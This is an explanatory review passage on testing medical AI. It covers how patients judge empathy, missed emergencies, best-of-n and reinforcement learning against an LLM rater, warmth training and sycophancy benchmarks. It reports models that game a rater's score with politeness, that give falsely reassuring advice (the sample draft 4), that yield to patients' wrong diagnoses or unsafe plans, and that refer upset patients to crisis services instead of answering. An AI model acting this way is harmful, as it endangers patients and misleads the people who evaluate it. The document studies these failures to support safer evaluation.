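Most comparisons hide which replies came from an AI, but real patients will usually know. In 2024, Yin and colleagues tested the effect of knowing. Participants wrote about a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat, as described in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). The AI's replies made participants feel more heard, as long as they believed a person had written them. According to the title of Yin's paper, an AI label reduces this benefit. In a 2025 experiment by Rubin, people also perceived less empathy in a reply when they believed it came from an AI. They particularly missed a sense that the writer shared their feelings or wanted to help.

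Festor and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up, written by people or by GPT-4. They saw it labelled as human, labelled as AI or with no label. Their average ratings out of 5 included these:

| What readers rated | Human text, labelled human | AI text, labelled human | AI text, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the advice | 3.64 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
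| Author detects the friend's feelings | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Author has similar feelings or experiences | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Author wants to engage with empathy | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

None of the label's overall effects met the study's threshold for statistical significance, but the table shows how the label could matter in practice. When all the advice is labelled as human, the AI's advice scores 0.49 points higher than the human advice on satisfaction. Honest labels cut that lead almost in half, to 0.27. On shared feelings, the human advice scores higher whichever labels are used, and honest labels widen its lead from 0.12 to 0.23.

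The two kinds of study may have different results because of who was rating. Yin's and Rubin's participants read replies to their own troubles, while Festor's judged advice to an imaginary friend. Patients in a consultation are also hearing about their own troubles, so Yin's and Rubin's results are probably the better guide to how they would react. An LLM rater that reads an anonymous transcript is at best in the position of Festor's participants. Adding "the doctor is an AI" to its prompt might lower its scores, but checking whether they fell by the right amount would require patients' ratings.

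Patients who know they are talking to an AI may still feel understood. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), users valued chatbots that grasped their situation and acknowledged their feelings, without believing that the chatbots cared about them. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) similarly separates people's judgement of a response from their judgement of its source. A questionnaire for patients of a medical AI should therefore ask separately whether they felt understood, whether they felt cared for, and whether they would rather have talked to a person. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht state in the title of a paper listed in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) that people choose human empathy even though they rate AI empathy higher.

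### Missed emergencies

Suppose the woman with the lung nodule tells a medical AI that she has been coughing up blood since last night and is short of breath. The AI replies that this must be frightening, explains in plain words that most small nodules are harmless, and suggests that she mention the blood at her scan in three months. An LLM rater could reasonably give this reply 5 for empathy, respect and clarity. The patient might give it 5 too, because she feels reassured. But she needs urgent care, because she could have a blood clot in her lungs.

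A communication score doesn't show whether medical advice contains a mistake unless the rubric covers that mistake and the rater can recognise it. Patients' own ratings don't solve this problem because, as Brodeur and colleagues note, patients can't always tell good medical advice from bad.

*AIPatient Arena* shows that a model can score well on communication and still be unsafe. GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for its questioning skills but did not ask about the patient's past medical history in 92.8% of consultations. The evaluator recorded a lack of empathy in 11.8% of MedGemma's consultations and 34.8% of GPT-5's, so a hospital choosing on empathy would prefer MedGemma. But MedGemma's rate of unsafe drug recommendations was 38.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the evaluator here too, so physicians should check the size of the gap in unsafe recommendations.

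The AI audiologist did better than the human audiologists on communication and safety. One of its consultations failed on appropriate escalation, compared with 17 of theirs. However, one of its 19 rules was not to send a patient back for urgent care if a specialist had already assessed the symptom, even if the symptom was getting worse. Li and colleagues found this by reading the rules, and say that clinicians would have to revise the rule before anyone used the system with patients.

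If communication and safety were averaged into one score, a system could miss an emergency and still score well by being warm. Developers should test safety separately, using cases that include warning signs, and reject any system that fails these tests, however well it communicates. Simulated patients should mention some of the warning signs only in passing, as happens in real conversations, and some patients should play them down.

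Such a test needs many cases. In the AMIE trial, the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. But with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The trial also provides little evidence about emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. If an AI handled 100 test emergencies without missing one, its true miss rate could also be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 emergencies with no misses.

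## When the score is used to train or select medical AI

A developer who tests a medical AI with an LLM rater can also use the scores to change how the AI replies. Replies that raise the score without helping the patient can then become more common.

### How a score becomes a target

The most direct way to train a medical AI on the score is reinforcement learning. The AI writes several replies to a simulated patient, and the LLM rater scores each one. The training software then adjusts the AI to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats over many conversations.

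Best-of-n selection uses the score without changing the AI. The AI writes n drafts of each reply, the rater scores them, and the patient sees only the highest-scoring one. A hospital makes a similar but slower selection when it buys the system with the highest communication score, and vendors who know the criterion will tune their next versions to it.

All three favour replies that the rater scores too highly. A reply can get the top score because it is good or because the rater overrated it, and overrating becomes a more likely factor as the rater compares more replies. In the text counselling study, a client's polite thanks led a model to predict a far higher rating than the client gave. An AI trained on such a rater's scores could learn to keep conversations polite instead of useful. Clinicians can also exploit a rater's weaknesses, but a training run tries far more phrasings than any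 doctor could.

### Choosing between four drafts

Suppose the woman with the lung nodule tells a medical AI that she has been losing weight and asks whether this can wait until her next scan. The AI writes four draft replies. The LLM rater scores each draft's communication from 1 to 5, and doctors estimate how much she would benefit from receiving it on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Reply | Score | Benefit |
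|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells her to phone the clinic this week | 3.2 | 6 |
| 2 | Acknowledges her fear about her sister's cancer, then tells her to phone this week | 4.2 | 8 |
| 3 | Draft 2 with added praise for speaking up | 4.5 | 8 |
| 4 | Comforts her warmly and says the weight loss is probably stress and can wait | 4.8 | 2 |

If the AI writes only the first draft, the benefit is 6. Choosing the better of the first two raises the benefit to 8, because the patient is more likely to act on advice that takes her fear seriously. Adding the third draft raises the score to 4.5 but leaves the benefit at 8. Adding the fourth raises the score again but cuts the benefit to 2. A developer who tracked only the score would see an improvement at every step.

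*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) describes a check that would catch part of this problem. Raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest still answers the person's question. Doing this to drafts 2 and 3 would leave identical advice, showing that the extra praise added nothing of substance. But draft 4 might pass, because the test doesn't cover whether the advice is right.

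If scores and benefits are bell-shaped across the drafts for one patient, and related in a straight line, the expected gains in standard deviations are related by

gain in benefit = r × gain in score

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts raises the score by about 1.77 standard deviations on average. If the correlation between score and benefit is 0.40, the benefit would rise by only 0.71 standard deviations. The gain would be even smaller if that relationship doesn't hold among the highest-scoring drafts, as in the example.

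The r in this formula is the correlation across drafts written for the same patient, which a validation study across visits doesn't measure. For example, a rater might identify bad visits mainly from patients' complaints, but those can't help it compare drafts that all answer the same message.

The choice of metric also matters. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) found that people disagree about how empathic a reply is but tend to agree on which of two replies to the same question is more empathic. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's judgements for 80% of pairs. SocioT, an automatic measure of warmth, matched them for only 31%, below the 50% expected by chance.

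### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training a model to sound warmer affects its accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The models learned by imitating warm examples, not by maximising a score, so the experiment tests the side effects of training for warmth, not whether models learn to exploit a rater.

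In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the rewriting instructions required GPT-4o to preserve all factual details, but also to provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and to write as if to a trusted friend. Those aims can conflict when the facts are alarming.

The researchers compared the original and warm models on 500 questions each from MedQA (medical exam questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and TriviaQA (general knowledge), and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the typical effect on plain questions because all of these averages are below 10.

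The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs to each question. The gap between the warm and original models then changed as follows:

| Version of the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration for or deference to the AI | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
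| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The effect of sadness is especially worrying in medicine, where many people who ask questions are frightened or upset. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives a medical example. Most models will say it is a myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". A patient who took this as agreement could delay calling an ambulance.

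Routine testing would probably have missed the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

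Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any retraining would have raised error rates as warmth training did. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

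### A rebuttal

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that much of the damage comes from the training data and not from warmth. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The models' accuracy on MedQA was:

| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
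| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy nearly as much as training on the warm ones, which is strong evidence that a fall in accuracy after warmth training isn't necessarily due to the warmth. This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because the cold training used the same conversations as the warm training and did little harm. Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the original replies, and the rebuttal didn't include cold training. The rebuttal also used only small models and about ten times as many conversations, so both studies could be right about the models they tested.

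The rebuttal's second experiment used 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test questions. Warm training on these changed MedQA accuracy by no more than two points in any model, but scores on a test of honesty under pressure fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. All three models were more honest when trained on the same questions with a tone suited to each question, such as professional for medicine and firm for false beliefs, than when trained to be warm. Warm training may therefore leave a model's medical knowledge intact while making it less likely to state an unwelcome fact.

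The two studies' findings also differ on emotional users. In the rebuttal's tests, adding an emotional remark to the question improved honesty in all six models but lowered accuracy on a medical reasoning test in five. The untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred upset patients to crisis services instead of answering.

The closest experiment to optimising a communication score is a small one in the same paper. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, using a reward based mainly on empathy, with terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. This was a single training run on one old model, so it shows that the trade-off can happen but not how common it is.

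### When patients disagree with the AI

Sycophancy, or agreeing too readily, also occurs in models not specially trained to be warm. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had nine models diagnose 1,391 written cases. An LLM playing the patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis, without reporting new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative.

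The two models that did best run the free versions of the most popular chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. They almost never accepted an invented disease, whereas Gemma 3 27B did so half the time. But their accuracy on the MedQA cases fell by about 12 percentage points when the patient proposed a plausible wrong diagnosis, partly because they often switched to a third diagnosis. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average.

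The test may overstate the problem for careful systems, because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. The patients' accounts also contained more clinical detail than most people would give.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models on 600 conversations in which the patient held an unsafe belief, such as that a warning symptom did not need medical care. A physician reviewed the safe answer for every case. The patient repeated the belief with a new kind of pressure at each turn, and an LLM judged whether the reply supported it:

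| Turn | What the patient does | Replies that support the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

At the third turn, 46.3% of replies were noncommittal, so the dip there is mostly not a recovery. The judge applied a strict standard, counting a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even with warnings attached. It agreed closely with two human annotators, though they checked conversations from only one model. Even GPT-5.4 Mini, the most resistant model, supported the unsafe belief at least once in half of its conversations. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%.

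When a model changes its answer to agree with the user, the new answer may be correct. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which simulates emergency patients who press for care that guidelines advise against, cites an evaluation of mathematical and medical answers. In that evaluation, 58% of responses were sycophantic, but models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 15% of cases.

### Three different harms

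False reassurance means telling a patient that a dangerous symptom is harmless, as draft 4 does. Manoranjan and colleagues included a simulated patient who feared a serious diagnosis and pressed for a more acceptable one. Conceding to that patient would be false reassurance. Conceding to a patient who claims a rare disease could instead lead to needless worry or treatment. The models conceded to the patient claiming a rare disease more often, in 43.0% of conversations.

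Misplaced trust means relying on the AI more than its accuracy justifies. Manoranjan and colleagues describe the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whose AI convinced him in 2025 that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. He refused it even after the AI was contradicted by two doctors who had written a study it cited. By the time he relented it was too late, and he died of his cancer. This case doesn't show that a warm tone caused the trust. Tests with simulated patients can't measure this harm, since no real person is deciding whether to believe the AI. Warnings may not prevent it. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people about sycophancy changed how they saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

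Agreement with a dangerous request differs from both because the patient already has a plan and wants approval. In one *MedPRESS* conversation, the patient wanted to take two products that both contained acetaminophen (paracetamol), a combination that can cause an overdose. GPT-OSS-120B advised against it for three turns, then gave in when the patient cited outside evidence, despite instructions not to be sycophantic. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites research in which models complied with illogical medical requests.

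### The case for warmth

A patient who expects to be judged may not mention her drinking or the tablets she has stopped taking, and correct advice won't help her if she ignores it. Warmth could help with both problems, which is why draft 2 in the example is better than draft 1. None of the warmth-training experiments measured disclosure or adherence, so they may have captured the harms of warmth but missed its main benefits. A trial with real patients would be needed to show whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

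There is also good evidence that models can offer support without giving less useful advice. Ariel and Laban had people score 4,134 replies from 18 models to requests for help. In situations where comfort was most likely to replace practical advice, this happened in 17.0% of GPT-4o's replies but in none of GPT-5.4's. The rate was 32.3% for GPT-4o mini and 2.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Training on preferences between replies can contribute to such improvements. When a distressed user also faced a practical obstacle, comfort replaced advice in 52.3% of one open model's replies before that training and 13.8% afterwards.

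A model can also offer too little warmth. When users wanted only emotional support, DeepSeek-V3 responded with problem-solving in 22.9% of cases, although it never gave comfort in place of advice in the harder situations.

Better training examples can reduce the conflict between warmth and safety. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on conversations in which a disagreeable user receives warm, calming replies. The models became warmer and more resistant to harmful requests, whereas ordinary warmth training often made them less resistant. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

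### Safeguards and how they could fail

If every version of a medical AI must meet a separate limit on unsafe replies, a higher communication score can't make up for exceeding it. A developer might instead subtract a penalty for each unsafe reply from the score, but better communication can then outweigh the penalty. Suppose a warmer style raises the average score by 0.3 before penalties but adds one unsafe reply per 100. A penalty of 10 for each one lowers the average by only 0.1, so training still favours the warmer style.

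The limit doesn't work if the test is too easy. A test that stopped after the first question in *MedPRESS* would have found unsafe agreement in about 6% of replies and missed the rise to 76%. Developers should test with patients who are upset, mistaken or persistent, and also with patients who are right, because an AI could otherwise pass by never changing its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) names this risk in its title.

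If the same LLM rater is used to train and test an AI, any flaw in the rater that the AI learned to exploit will also raise its test score. A rater from another company helps, but the two may share a preference for polite or familiar answers. Ariel and Laban used judges from two companies. On whether comfort had replaced advice, weighted kappa between the judges' average and two outside human raters was only 0.49, compared with 0.79 between the human raters. They use LLM judges for screening and people for the final comparison. Even an independent rater becomes part of training if the developer repeatedly uses its scores to choose between versions.

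In regular surveys, patients can report whether they felt heard, but someone who has just received false reassurance may give the top rating. Asking again a few weeks later, and checking whether the patient needed urgent care, would catch some of these cases. Surveys would still miss rare harms. If one conversation in 1,000 gives dangerous reassurance, a random survey of 400 patients has a 67% chance of including no one who received it. The most seriously harmed patients may also be too ill to reply.

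**Incident review.** Clinicians can read the full conversation whenever a patient comes to harm or nearly does, which can uncover problems too rare for a survey to detect. This works only if someone connects the harm to the AI. A patient who waited too long to seek care may not know that the AI's advice was wrong, and the emergency doctor may not know that the patient had consulted an AI. With patients' consent, the developer could look for such cases by reviewing conversations that came shortly before an emergency admission. The reviewers also need the authority to withdraw the AI, or they may keep documenting a mistake they can't stop.

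### Medical-device rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but it has not yet set specific requirements for generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Patients are therefore consulting chatbots that the FDA has not reviewed as medical devices.

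The paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that patient-facing functions may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. By this reasoning, an AI that tells a patient she can wait to get her weight loss checked should face more scrutiny than one that explains what a nodule is.

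According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not appear to plan a separate standard of evidence for these devices. It expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not only the general-purpose model it is built on. This matters because warmth training can reduce accuracy after the underlying model has passed its tests. The FDA's paper leaves open which functions count as devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

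The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that controls after sale may require new legal powers. The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 comments and conflicting advice, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers' groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the groups consider these companies best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Until the FDA decides, a hospital that wants a vendor to run safety tests, disclose its training targets or report incidents will have to put those duties in the contract.
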